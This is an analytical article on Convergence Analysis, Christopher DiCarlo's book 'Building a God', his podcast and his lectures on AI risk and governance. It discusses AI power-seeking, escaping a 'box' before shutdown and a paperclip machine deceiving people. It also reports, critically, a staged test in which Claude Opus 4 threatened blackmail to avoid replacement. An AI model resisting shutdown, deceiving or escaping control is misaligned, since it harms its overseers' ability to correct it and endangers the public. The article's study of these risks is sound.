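# Christopher DiCarlo's "Building a God", his podcast, and Convergence Analysis's public outreach on AI risk

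## Convergence Analysis and its reasons for addressing the public

Convergence Analysis is a small nonprofit think tank that studies how advanced artificial intelligence might develop and how governments could limit its dangers. It writes mostly for researchers and policymakers. Since 2024 it has also run a programme called AI Awareness, which tries to inform the public about AI risk. The programme's best-known figure is Christopher DiCarlo, a Canadian philosopher who wrote the book *Building a God* (January 2025) and hosts the podcast *All Thinks Considered*.

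Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than any human at nearly every kind. Convergence builds its scenarios around a different milestone, transformative AI, which is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, such as an inescapable dystopia.

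Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend. DiCarlo illustrated the difficulty with an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in a mid-2024 interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen for The Good Men Project. A character orders his spaceship to keep a passenger safe, and the ship kills a man who bangs on it. The passenger tells it not to do that again, so the ship, still following its orders, paralyses the next man.

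### From a collaboration to an institute

Convergence began in 2017 as a research collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain. The launch announcement, Kristoffersson and Cheng's *Announcing Convergence Analysis* (2024), describes four years of work on strategy for reducing existential risk, followed by two years of hiring. In 2023, the organisation's work was not yet limited to AI. Impala's *Convergence Analysis*, a summary of its tax filing for that year, lists about $285,000 for existential risk strategy, $114,000 for modelling cooperation between AI developers and $86,000 for research on pandemic defence.

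Convergence Analysis launched publicly on 7 March 2024 with a team of about ten. Kristoffersson and Deric Cheng gave shortening timelines to advanced AI as a reason for urgency, and they set out a theory of change describing how the organisation's work should reduce risk. Under this theory, reducing risk requires understanding the problem, saying concretely what people can do about it, and spreading that information.

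Convergence gave each task a programme. Scenario research, which it also calls AI Clarity, maps the ways AI might develop. AI Governance examines specific policies, because Convergence thought campaigners had made dozens of proposals without checking whether they were feasible or what harm they might do. Its reports cover both practical measures, such as national registers of AI models and chips, and grand strategy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for the United States to race towards ASI are also reasons to avoid the race. If ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival state that puts its survival first has reason to go to war before it loses the race. AI Awareness carries out the third task through books, podcasts and teaching.

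### Planning for several futures

The argument for scenario planning, the method behind AI Clarity, starts with the weaknesses of forecasting. Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), points to a large survey in which AI experts disagreed widely and gave different answers when the wording of a question changed. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters barely beat chance, though an analysis of a different set of AI questions found better results. Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar past events, but there are no earlier transitions to transformative AI from which to calculate one.

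Katzke instead proposes preparing for several futures at once. The planner first chooses strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that would change which policy is right, such as how soon transformative AI arrives or how hard alignment is. The planner then gives each parameter a few possible values and combines them into scenarios. Katzke takes three timelines from the economist Anton Korinek (business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, AGI in about 5) and three levels of alignment difficulty from the AI company Anthropic (optimistic, intermediate, pessimistic), which together make nine scenarios. The planner tests each candidate strategy in all nine to see where it works and fails.

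Combining parameters matters because they interact in ways that an analysis of timelines alone would miss. A cautious person would probably prefer 20 years before AGI to 5, but if alignment is easy, the earlier date might be better because the benefits would arrive sooner at little extra risk.

The method quickly becomes unwieldy. Katzke puts the limit of straightforward reasoning at around four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law produced 486 combinations, so they examined most parameters separately. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations, which they reduced to four scenarios by clustering expert forecasts. This reintroduces the expert judgment that Katzke had just found inadequate. The method also still requires judging how likely the scenarios are, since a strategy that works in four out of nine is attractive only if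 those four are likely enough. Katzke accepts this and offers the method as a complement to forecasting.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, asked Convergence's scenario programme for informal feedback while drafting its own AI scenarios. It also took part in the AI Scenarios Network, a study group that Convergence founded.

### Four scenarios from two questions

Katzke tried the approach on a small case in Convergence Analysis' *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* (April 2024), with feedback from DiCarlo and other colleagues. The article's two parameters are whether transformative AI will be agentic by default and whether such agents would seek power by default. An agentic AI uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.

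The main doubt about agency comes from the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services. A translation system, for example, needs broad knowledge, but it stops once it has translated the text and doesn't need long-term goals. Katzke agrees that AI could develop this way, but suspects that some valuable tasks will be easier to automate with a single agent, and that a company hoping to be first may take this easier but riskier route.

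The argument that AI systems would seek power rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals help achieve a very wide range of final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of such intermediate goals includes self-preservation and acquiring resources. Katzke and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) both treat nearly all of these as forms of power. On this view, an AI system would have reason to gather power almost regardless of its final goals.

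Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, objects with the example of a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would just delay the milk. Gallow does find that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave it more choices later, but the size of that bias is an open question, and such a bias is far from an attempt to take over the world.

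Katzke answers that nobody will pick an AI system's goals at random. Developers will probably build systems to pursue things people want and train them on data people produced, and power is useful for many human goals. This seems right, and it makes the argument for power-seeking stronger than Gallow's version. The argument still assumes a system that reasons consistently from its goals to the best means of achieving them. A system could be superhuman because of many separate habits and heuristics, and never seek power.

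Crossing the two parameters gives four scenarios, each with its own rough strategy:

| | Agents seek power by default | Agents do not seek power by default |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is agentic by default** | Existential catastrophe is the default outcome. Avoid building transformative AI. | AI systems are potential collaborators. Other threats take priority, and people may have to treat AI systems as moral peers. |
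| **AI is not agentic by default** | A single agent, built by anyone, could threaten catastrophe. Avoid building agents, and use AI services to develop defences quickly. | AI systems are tools. Misuse and other threats that involve no AI agent dominate. |

The advice in the grid ranges from building nothing to policing misuse, depending on two disputed points. But Katzke gives each box its own strategy and never tests one strategy across all four, which was supposed to be the purpose of the exercise. He calls the scenarios speculative. The situation has also changed since 2024. According to the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI systems in 2026 already operate with high autonomy, which makes the upper row more pressing and leaves power-seeking as the point to settle.

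### What would count as winning

Convergence asks for a theory of victory because avoiding catastrophe is a vague target. The term is borrowed from warfare and here means an explicit account of what a safe outcome would look like and how to reach it. Keeping the risk low and steady is not enough, because small risks accumulate. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (June 2024) therefore calls for an outcome in which the risk stays negligible for a very long time and humanity can still choose among different futures. It discusses three candidates.

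An international moratorium would halt AI development beyond some threshold. The idea is simple but hard to enforce, because every state would have to give up military and economic advantages and trust the others to do the same. A reader commenting on the article thought it understated the problem. As algorithms improve, a personal computer might one day run a dangerous system, so a permanent ban would have to cover more than data centres.

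An "AI Leviathan" would be a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that could stop anyone else from building a dangerous rival. The article compares the idea with Bertrand Russell's suggestion, shortly after Hiroshima, that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm. The Leviathan would solve the enforcement problem. But if its builders got the alignment wrong, or merely wrote bad rules, there might be no way to correct the mistake.

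Defensive acceleration takes its name from an essay by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Under this approach, governments would direct money and research so that defensive uses of AI, such as cybersecurity and pandemic protection, stay ahead of offensive ones. But profit-seeking companies have no particular reason to favour defence, and it is often hard to tell in advance whether a technology will help defence or offence.

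The authors do not choose between the strategies. A December 2024 follow-up that Convergence wrote with Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures, *Analysis of global AI governance strategies*, comes closer to testing them. It compares a moratorium with two other strategies under different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. In that comparison, cooperative development, for instance, does best when alignment is easy and timelines are longer.

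### Why tell the public?

*AI governance needs a theory of victory* suggests favouring measures that support several theories of victory if none is clearly best, and gives raising public awareness of AI risk as a possible example. This would plausibly help bring about a moratorium, since governments would need voters to accept large sacrifices. It is much less obvious that awareness would help bring about an AI Leviathan, because a well-informed public might oppose building one.

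Convergence Analysis's main argument for addressing the public is that people understand too little about AI risk. At the launch, it wrote that people were increasingly aware of AI's potential risks but had little grasp of how the dangers might appear in the near future, and knew little about practical ways of governing AI. A year later, the *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reported that the organization's outreach had confirmed that the public was "curious but widely undereducated" about AI. The review argued that this lack of education limited support for AI safety work and left people unable to make informed decisions about their own futures. It also predicted major public backlashes as the technology crossed certain thresholds.

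The review cites no survey for any of this, and it is doubtful that poor knowledge leads to weak support. People who learn more about AI may decide that extinction is a remote worry. Katzke's own article describes a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, argued about existential risks for months. The experts argued for a much higher risk of extinction from AI but did not persuade the superforecasters.

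DiCarlo makes a different argument, which is harder to refute. He told Jacobsen that people have a right to know what AI companies are trying to build, and to vote for politicians who understand it. If a system escaped control and began shutting down electrical grids, he said, the public would ask why nobody had informed them or given them a say. This argument holds whether or not informed citizens agree with Convergence.

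### Christopher DiCarlo

DiCarlo has spent much of his career teaching critical thinking. His earlier books include *How to Become a Really Good Pain in the Ass*, a guide to asking awkward questions, and he has lobbied for Ontario's schools to teach critical thinking. His interest in AI predates his job at Convergence, where he was senior researcher and ethicist at the time of the 2024 interview. In the 1990s he proposed the OSTOK Project, an "inference machine" that would draw conclusions better than people can and so help to cure cancer or solve climate change. He reasoned that people build telescopes to see farther, so they could also build a big brain to think better. He did not find financial or political backing for the project. He also drafted an international accord under which developers would register their work and an independent body could punish those who went too far. He says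 ChatGPT drew him back to the subject by convincing him that very powerful AI was perhaps four years away rather than forty.

### Convergence since 2025

In March 2025 Convergence Analysis said its money would run out in June. It had a budget of $875,000 for the year and needed another $440,000 to reach December. Its largest project at the time was about economics. *Forging a new AGI social contract* opened a series of essays on how taxation, redistribution and company ownership might have to change if AGI replaces a wide range of office and professional work.

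Convergence was still operating after the June deadline. In *AI Readiness Objectives for AGI preparedness*, a Manifund fundraising page from about spring 2026, it sought $250,000 for a guide to how governments should prepare for AGI. The team had drafted nine objectives after more than 30 expert consultations, and planned to check the EU's AI Act and the US AI Action Plan against them. Over the previous year, donors had paid for roughly one full-time researcher on the project. That money was due to last until May 2026, and without more the team expected to pause the work indefinitely.

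Gwyn Glasser leads the project, with support from Elliot McKernon and Kristoffersson. The page does not mention DiCarlo, though a governance project would have little need for him. It is unclear whether Convergence was still operating in late 2026, or whether DiCarlo still worked there.

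## What "Building a God" argues

*Building a God* (DiCarlo, 2025) is a 352-page book for a general audience. Part I covers what readers should know about AI, with three chapters on its history, benefits and harms. Part II has three chapters on what readers can do. The book also includes appendixes, a glossary and notes.

Part II begins with general reasoning skills. Chapter 4, "Critical Thinking and Ethical Reasoning", teaches what DiCarlo calls the ABCs: building an argument whose premises support its conclusion, noticing biases (including your own), and considering context. It then introduces ethical theories so that readers who think some use of AI is wrong can explain why. A utilitarian would ask whether that use brings the greatest good to the greatest number, while someone who puts rights first would object to sacrificing a few people for the rest. The book also argues for international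 regulation.

### People must give the god its morals

The title reverses the story of traditional religion, in which the gods came first and gave people their rules. As DiCarlo explained to Jacobsen before the book came out, people are now building the god, so they have to decide which rules to give it. By "god" he means a machine that draws inferences far better than people can and sees connections they have missed. In The Second City's *Christopher DiCarlo* (2025), a podcast interview, he reserved the word "godlike" for ASI, which he thinks could arise if people let an AGI feed back on itself and grow steadily more powerful.

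DiCarlo holds that AGI is inevitable. He borrows the point from the writer Sam Harris, who says the date makes no difference because the race has started and nobody is going to stop it, even if AGI is 50 years away. DiCarlo adds that sceptics were wrong when they said that computers would never play chess very well, then that computers would lose at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and then that Go was too complicated for them. In 2024 he said that most people expected AGI in 2 to 10 years.

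DiCarlo doesn't claim to know how AGI will arrive. Some researchers think more computing power and data will be enough. Others think a machine needs a body and experience of moving through the world before it can think like a person. Still others expect AGI to come from many systems that share whatever any one of them learns.

DiCarlo's claim that AGI is inevitable is stronger than he needs, and it conflicts with the rest of his argument. He wants an international body that can stop dangerous projects, which assumes that they can be stopped. He told Jacobsen to treat the prediction as a conditional: if developers keep adding computing power and data, and if this is enough, AGI will follow. This version is much easier to defend, and it leaves room for policy to change what developers do.

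### Align it, control it or contain it

DiCarlo argues that whoever builds such a machine should first try to align it with human values. If that fails, they should control it by keeping it in a "box", sealed off from the outside world. If it gets out anyway, people should still be able to contain the damage.

To show how alignment can fail, DiCarlo retells Nick Bostrom's story of a machine whose only job is to make paperclips. Everyone is pleased with it until it runs short of raw material, notices that human bodies contain usable matter, and works out how to deceive and kill people to get it. Like the spaceship that paralyses a man to keep its passenger safe, the machine is following its instructions, but its builders forgot to say what it must not do.

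Three layers of protection might all fail for the same reason. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If a single cause, such as a machine that can outwit its builders, would defeat every layer, the chance is close to one in ten. DiCarlo's own account suggests that the failures would share a cause. He says people won't get a second chance with AI, because an escaped superintelligence will have found a way around them by the time anyone thinks of switching it off.

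### Technoselection

DiCarlo coined the word "technoselection" for AI systems directing the design of their own successors. He says that for most of the history of life, natural selection determined which organisms reproduced. Then people began to breed plants and animals for traits they liked. In the next stage, he says, machines will choose how to improve themselves.

DiCarlo uses giraffes to contrast biological evolution with AI self-improvement. A giraffe that can't reach the top leaves can't choose to give its calves longer necks. Necks lengthen only if longer-necked giraffes leave more offspring over many generations. An AI system could work out what its successor needs and build it at once. DiCarlo calls this Lamarckian, after the biologist who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Engineering would be a closer comparison, because Lamarckian inheritance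 doesn't involve planning either.

Technoselection gives a reason to think that people could lose track of what they have built, because the changes would come too fast to check. It gives much less reason to expect the successors to be hostile, whereas natural selection does give one. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes how the pests and bacteria that best evade our attempts to destroy them survive to reproduce, which makes them harder to get rid of. A designer can select for other traits, as dog breeders did. DiCarlo says that technoselection is "no longer Darwinian", so he can't readily use natural selection to explain why machines would be selfish.

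DiCarlo can still appeal to the paperclip problem, because a system with a faulty goal would probably design a successor to pursue the same goal, and the successor would be better at it. So the danger in technoselection comes mostly from the first system in the line, which people still design.

Biologists have since taken up the Darwinian version. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) reports on a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can evolve, and says such systems might bring about a major evolutionary transition, of which there have been only seven or eight in almost four billion years. This makes DiCarlo's interest in selection look less eccentric than it may have in 2024. But if AI systems start to copy themselves and compete, they would be undergoing natural selection, which is close to the opposite of what he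 meant by technoselection.

### Angels or a god

DiCarlo suggests that building many specialised machines would be safer than building the god. He imagines a system that plans a trip to California better than any person could and can do nothing else. It could never develop the goal of taking over the world. He calls such systems "AGI angels", although a machine that only plans trips is not AGI in the usual sense.

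DiCarlo doubts that people would be content with angels. He expects that someone will eventually want an "AGI god" that does everything, and will join the specialised systems together to make one. He thinks the curiosity behind great inventions could be our downfall. The heads of technology companies want to be pioneers, and each may believe that he alone can keep such a system under control.

Joining the angels together would not necessarily produce a god. According to *The Open Agency Model*, people usually picture advanced AI as a unitary agent, a single system with its own goals and possibly secret plans, which they have to confront. In an open agency, separate systems propose and assess plans, and people choose among them. This arrangement could have very broad abilities without any one machine being in charge. DiCarlo's worry about human nature still applies, though, as does Katzke's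 point that a company hoping to be first may prefer a single agent.

### What a 5% risk establishes

DiCarlo bases his case for precaution on uncertainty. He repeatedly told Jacobsen that "nobody knows" whether the machine will obey, turn violent or become conscious. He said the usual estimates of the chance of harm to humankind range from 5% to 20%, and argued that even 5% would be reason enough to act and to bring the risk as close to zero as possible.

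If nobody knows, these percentages are little more than informed opinion. The argument still holds, because it needs only a risk that is too large to ignore. It also depends on which outcome the 5% refers to. DiCarlo speaks loosely of "nasty stuff", which could mean anything from a long power cut to extinction. If he means extinction, then with about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Lowering it by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, which would justify a great deal of expense and delay.

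But the figure cannot tell anyone which precaution to take. The net value of a policy is roughly

(p₀ − p₁) × L − C

where p₀ is the risk without the policy, p₁ the risk with it, L the loss if disaster strikes, and C the policy's cost, including any benefits of AI that it delays. DiCarlo's 5% is p₀, which is the same whatever policy is under consideration. Choosing between policies requires p₁ and C, and these are what people disagree about.

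Suppose a treaty would cut the risk from 5% to 1% if the major powers kept to it, but widespread cheating would drive the work into secret laboratories and raise the risk to 10%. If q is the chance that they comply, the risk under the treaty is q × 1% + (1 − q) × 10%, which is below 5% only when q is more than about 56%. Two people who agree on the 5% could therefore disagree about the treaty because one trusts governments more than the other.

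DiCarlo starts from a 5% chance of catastrophe and asks for a global accord. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, whose own estimate had fallen to 5% when he was interviewed for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), thinks that global coordination on safe AI is no longer plausible. He hopes instead that aligned AI systems will recognise shared ideas of the good and band together in defence. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that the market now favours alignment because misaligned products don't sell.

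### The accord and the nuclear comparison

DiCarlo wanted the UN or an independent organisation to develop his 1990s accord. Registration would let everyone know who was doing what and where, and developers would have to be transparent and accountable. If a company or country went "too far too fast", the body enforcing the accord could shut down its project and punish it.

The publisher's description of the book lists similar possibilities, including a UN charter that every member state signs and a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In an interview with the podcaster Mitch Joel, DiCarlo discussed an AI version of the Geneva Conventions and an IAEA for algorithms. The Geneva Conventions set rules of conduct in war, whereas the IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Neither has the power DiCarlo wants. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can report it to the UN Security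 Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each hold a veto.

DiCarlo considers the control of nuclear technology a success. He says mutually assured destruction restrained governments, and tracking uranium and plutonium shows what countries are doing. He wonders whether advanced chips could be tracked the way uranium is, and answers "maybe yes, maybe no". His colleagues at Convergence Analysis had a more definite view. Their 2024 assessment of a system for registering chips led to a joint proposal with researchers from other think tanks. The proposal reached the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives, which shelved it.

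DiCarlo weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons when he explains why AI may be more dangerous. He told the broadcaster Andrew Keen that AI could destroy humanity without any person deciding to use it. Deterrence works on people who fear retaliation, so it would not restrain such a system. The tracking of materials does carry over from nuclear weapons to AI, but it would have to work before anyone builds the dangerous machine.

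### How Convergence's proposals differ

Registration, the first part of the accord, is also the subject of a detailed Convergence report. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government keep a database of the most capable models. Before releasing a model to the public, its developer would report details such as its size, the computing power and data used to train it, and any safety test results, then confirm or update the entry twice a year. Companies that failed to register would be fined a share of their annual turnover, but the main pressure to register would be the threat of lost sales, because businesses could not lawfully use an unregistered model that was powerful enough to require registration.

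Like DiCarlo, McKernon and colleagues look to nuclear regulation for a precedent, in their case the American registry of products that contain nuclear material. But they ask for much less than he does. Their registry would require no licence and set no safety standards, because they think methods for testing AI are still too immature to enforce. A developer could register an alarming model and then release it, unless another law forbade this. They want the registry to be national because only a national government has the courts and regulators to make companies comply.

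The registry has a larger gap for anyone who shares DiCarlo's fears, because registration comes just before public release. DiCarlo wants to know about projects while they are still in development. A company that keeps a powerful system for its own use has nothing to register and no customers to lose, and a system that escapes during development would never have appeared in the database. Still, a single country could set up the registry without waiting for the others, and later laws could use it to decide which models need audits or a pause.

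Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further than DiCarlo. He imagines a world with a single AGI controlled mainly by a Global AGI Agency, whereas DiCarlo's body would police the builders of many systems. The UN, the IEEE (an association of engineers) and a coalition of governments and companies would support the agency. Bullock prefers an open agency to a unitary agent because he expects it to be safer, more transparent and easier to control. His open agency would be something like DiCarlo's angels under public management.

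Bullock presents this as an idealised scenario and lists ten challenges to it, including centralised power, resistance from companies and the difficulty of getting countries to cooperate. DiCarlo's accord faces most of these too. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a trade-off that applies to both proposals. Compared with a project led by the UN, one run by a smaller group of countries would be more feasible and less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. But it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, so the race might continue.

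DiCarlo also leaves open how far is "too far". In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a stricter approach, which would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until work could proceed safely, while people kept access to current, safe applications. Even if this seems excessive, it helps to agree on a limit beforehand, because a body with the power to punish but no agreed threshold would have to argue about each case while the race continued.

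"Building a God" seems to include little of Convergence's scenario method. DiCarlo mentioned the scenario work to Jacobsen, but it appears neither in his outline of the book nor in Convergence's description of it. His argument mostly concerns one future, in which AGI arrives, improves itself and may escape. The chapter on critical thinking usefully teaches readers to question an argument, but that is a different skill from testing a policy against several futures.

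### The reviews

Tolbert (2025) reviewed the book for *The Journal of Values-Based Leadership*. In a mostly unfavourable review for the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*, an unnamed reviewer called the book "scattered" and said it didn't stand out in a crowded field.

The reviewer accuses DiCarlo of exaggerating when he ranks controlling AI above preventing climate change, nuclear annihilation and world hunger. DiCarlo made a similar claim to Jacobsen, calling it the most important question humanity faces. He could reply that a well-controlled AI might help with the other problems, as he hoped OSTOK would. But the reviewer seems to be right, because a ranking requires comparing how likely each disaster is and how much good extra effort would do, and "nobody knows" is a poor basis for that.

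The magazine also objects that AGI becomes conscious in the book "by means unspecified" and then disobeys its ethical commands. This is a fair criticism of DiCarlo's account of consciousness, and he gave Jacobsen no mechanism for it either. But it doesn't apply to his better examples, the paperclip machine and the spaceship, which do harm by obeying and don't need to be conscious. DiCarlo treated the two dangers separately in the interview, and his argument would be nearly as strong without consciousness.

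Publishers Weekly complains that the book nearly loses sight of AI during a chapter-length explanation of ethics and critical thinking, with sections on cultural relativism, religion and Thomas Hobbes. DiCarlo included the chapter deliberately, because people who have to choose the morals of a god need some practice in thinking about morals. But someone who bought a book about AI may not want to learn that an argument needs at least one premise. The book also has long quotations on nearly every page, which make it feel to the reviewer like a collection of other people's thoughts. DiCarlo does not defend the quotations in his interviews.

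DiCarlo asks who decides which "human values" to program into AI and what acting on them would mean. The reviewer finds these objections sound but sees no alternative in the book, which is the most serious charge against it. DiCarlo did suggest an alternative to Jacobsen, a version of the golden rule in which the machine shouldn't harm others because it wouldn't want to harm itself. This assumes that the machine cares what happens to it and that people want to be treated as it does, and both assumptions might be false for an AI built to make paperclips. He also suggested that less advanced AI systems might help write the ethical guidelines, though someone would still have to judge their advice. The accord is a better answer because governments could agree to inspect and stop dangerous projects without first agreeing on what a good machine would value.

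## The podcast, lectures and interviews

DiCarlo told Jacobsen that his job at Convergence was to use his standing as a public intellectual to "bang this gong as loudly as possible". He thought that only about 400 people were working on the problem and that most of the world had no idea companies were racing to build AGI. He said governments were discussing bias, misinformation and job losses but paying much less attention to existential risk.

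### "All Thinks Considered"

*All Thinks Considered* is a series of long conversations, released as audio and video. DiCarlo's speaker profile describes it as open discussion of current issues with thinkers, politicians and entertainers, using critical thinking and ethical reasoning. The podcast was not originally about AI, but in mid-2024 he told Jacobsen that the second season was "devoted entirely" to it.

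Convergence Analysis dates the podcast, *All Thinks Considered*, to January 2024. Apple Podcasts lists it as active from 2023 and names DiCarlo as its creator and copyright holder, so he may have started it on his own. Convergence counted 23 episodes in its review of 2024, close to the 26 that his planned fortnightly schedule would have produced. By March 2026, Apple listed 41 episodes, the latest from 2025. At most 18 of them came out in 2025, so the pace had dropped, and the podcast may since have stopped.

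Two guests work on AI. Steve Omohundro put forward an early version of the instrumental convergence argument for power-seeking AI, and Robert Trager studies how countries could govern AI together. Other guests are public thinkers with wider interests, such as the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Several have no obvious connection to AI. Mick West investigates conspiracy theories, Kelly Carlin is the daughter of the comedian George Carlin, and Charles McVety is a Canadian evangelical leader. DiCarlo said of McVety that he had never liked anyone so much with whom he disagreed more.

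Pinker is the guest most likely to have challenged DiCarlo about AI. He has argued elsewhere that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that a machine clever enough to turn people into paperclips would be clever enough to understand that nobody wanted this. The usual reply is that understanding what people meant doesn't make a machine care about it. This disagreement is central to *Building a God*, and it would suit the podcast because DiCarlo enjoys talking to people he disagrees with. Omohundro and Trager are less likely to have disputed the basic case, since DiCarlo shares Omohundro's worry about self-improving machines and wants the kind of international governance that Trager studies.

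DiCarlo also hoped to get Keanu Reeves on the podcast and make him a spokesperson for AI safety. Reeves would attract attention, but he is famous for *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved humanity, and DiCarlo tries in some of his interviews to discourage people from picturing AI that way.

### Courses and the book tour

In 2024 Convergence's AI Awareness programme ran two introductory courses on AI ethics with Toronto Metropolitan University's Life Institute, which offers classes to people over 50. DiCarlo often teaches there. Convergence also reported "numerous" public lectures that year, but did not list them.

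Convergence planned a book tour for 2025, starting in May, with talks, interviews and town hall discussions in major cities across Canada and the United States. It would film the events for the podcast and social media, and perhaps bring in well-known science communicators. It had spent $40,000 on publicity for the book in 2024. But its 2025 budget had only $25,000 for the whole organisation's travel, and the tour was due to start a month before Convergence expected to run out of money.

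The known talks after May were online. Contact North, an Ontario organisation that supports online learning, advertised an hour-long webinar for 11 June in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2025), and DiCarlo's slides are on its website. On 20 September he spoke on Zoom to two secular groups, the Freethought Society and the Humanist Society of Santa Barbara. Robert Bernstein attended that talk and wrote a long account of it for Edhat, a Santa Barbara news site. It is unclear whether any of the town halls happened.

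The McConnell Center's *AI and the Future of Humanity with Dr. Christopher DiCarlo* announced a later event, a free public lecture to be held in person at the University of Louisville on 2 September 2026. It still describes him as Convergence's senior researcher and ethicist, though event organisers often reuse old biographies.

### The lecture

DiCarlo gives versions of the same lecture to different audiences. His slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* follow the plan of the book.

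He begins with the Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then separates narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from AGI and ASI. To illustrate narrow AI, he told Jacobsen that a robot vacuum cleaner will never announce that it wants to be an accountant.

These categories are easy to remember, but ChatGPT fits them badly. DiCarlo's slides describe everything beyond narrow AI as "entirely theoretical", which would make ChatGPT narrow. Yet he told the Santa Barbara audience that ChatGPT had written an essay on *Hamlet* in iambic pentameter in five seconds, and it can also translate a letter or write code. A beginner could reasonably ask why such a program counts as narrow. The answer matters because the lecture depends on AGI being something distinct that does not yet exist.

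DiCarlo apparently asked ChatGPT for his ten benefits, and they are rather bland on the slides, where customer service gets as much room as medicine. He was more specific in Santa Barbara, where he described AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said scientists knew about 194,000 protein structures before AlphaFold and now have more than 200 million.

Ten harms follow:

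1. systems that nobody can interpret
2. bias
3. loss of privacy
4. misalignment
5. dependence on AI
6. unemployment
7. an arms race
8. damage to mental health and human connection
9. misinformation
10. existential risk

DiCarlo puts existential risk last, although he considers it the most serious. This probably helps with a general audience, because someone who finds extinction far-fetched will already have heard nine other reasons to want AI regulated. He also told the Santa Barbara audience that a caller had imitated his son's voice, and he advised families to agree on a safe word.

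The ending is much starker. DiCarlo says in the slides that if we get AI right, we can solve climate change and world hunger and have peace, and that if we don't, it could destroy us all. This leaves out the outcomes in between, where most of the harms on his list belong, including mass unemployment and convincing fake videos.

DiCarlo asks listeners to educate themselves, join a concerned group, boycott certain technology companies, talk to friends and politicians, vote strategically and donate. In Santa Barbara he also encouraged them to try ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Grok, which is hard to reconcile with a boycott. His main proposal there was an international governing body. Voters could more easily press politicians for a national measure, such as the registry of AI models that his colleagues had proposed.

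### Getting the facts right

A few of DiCarlo's claims in the lecture are wrong or misleading. One slide describes the image generator DALL-E 3 as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-4. That figure belongs to the original DALL-E of 2021, which OpenAI based on GPT-3, so he seems to have updated the names and kept the number. According to Bernstein, he also said that AI already uses more power than all of Japan. The International Energy Agency had forecast that all data centres combined, including those unrelated to AI, would pass Japan's consumption by about 2030.

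DiCarlo's account of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a more important case. He told the audience that the model had concealed its intentions to avoid being shut down, and that all large language models had done this. His example was the model's threat to tell an engineer's wife about an affair. The threat came from a test in which Anthropic had invented the company, the affair and the plan to replace the model. Bernstein's account doesn't mention that the situation was staged.

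The test is still better evidence than anything DiCarlo had offered Jacobsen a year earlier, when his main examples of misalignment were a cartoon spaceship and an imaginary paperclip machine. In the test, a real system resorted to blackmail without anyone telling it to. But this shows what a model may do when its designers deliberately leave it few options, not how often models behave this way in ordinary use. The claim about "all" models is also too strong, because nobody has tested all of them.

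### Changing the message for different audiences

DiCarlo was already talking publicly about the dangers of AI in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, when Payne (2022) posted an interview with him, *Will Artificial Intelligence bolster or destroy humanity*, for the Centre for Inquiry Canada. So his account that ChatGPT drew him back to the subject isn't quite accurate, although ChatGPT may explain why he made the subject his main work.

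The book brought him many more invitations. In January 2025 he appeared on DataFramed, a podcast for people who work with data, where he rejected the idea of a robot uprising. He said present harms were important but ranked existential risk above them. This is a sensible approach for listeners who build or use AI and would probably dismiss a story about killer robots. He was less restrained in Santa Barbara, where he imagined a superintelligence sending a bee-sized drone to make someone drive off a bridge.

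DiCarlo also gave interviews for business audiences and the general public. In *Is 2025 the year we build an AI god*, Strange asked which companies were making the most progress towards AGI. DiCarlo discussed regulation and human reasoning on The Good Question Podcast (2025) in March, and appeared on Boston public radio in April in WBUR's *Ask the ethicist* (2025). He spoke to business listeners in Joel's *Christopher DiCarlo On AI, Ethics, And The Hope We Get It Right*, covering health care, deepfakes, the erosion of democracy and his regulatory proposals.

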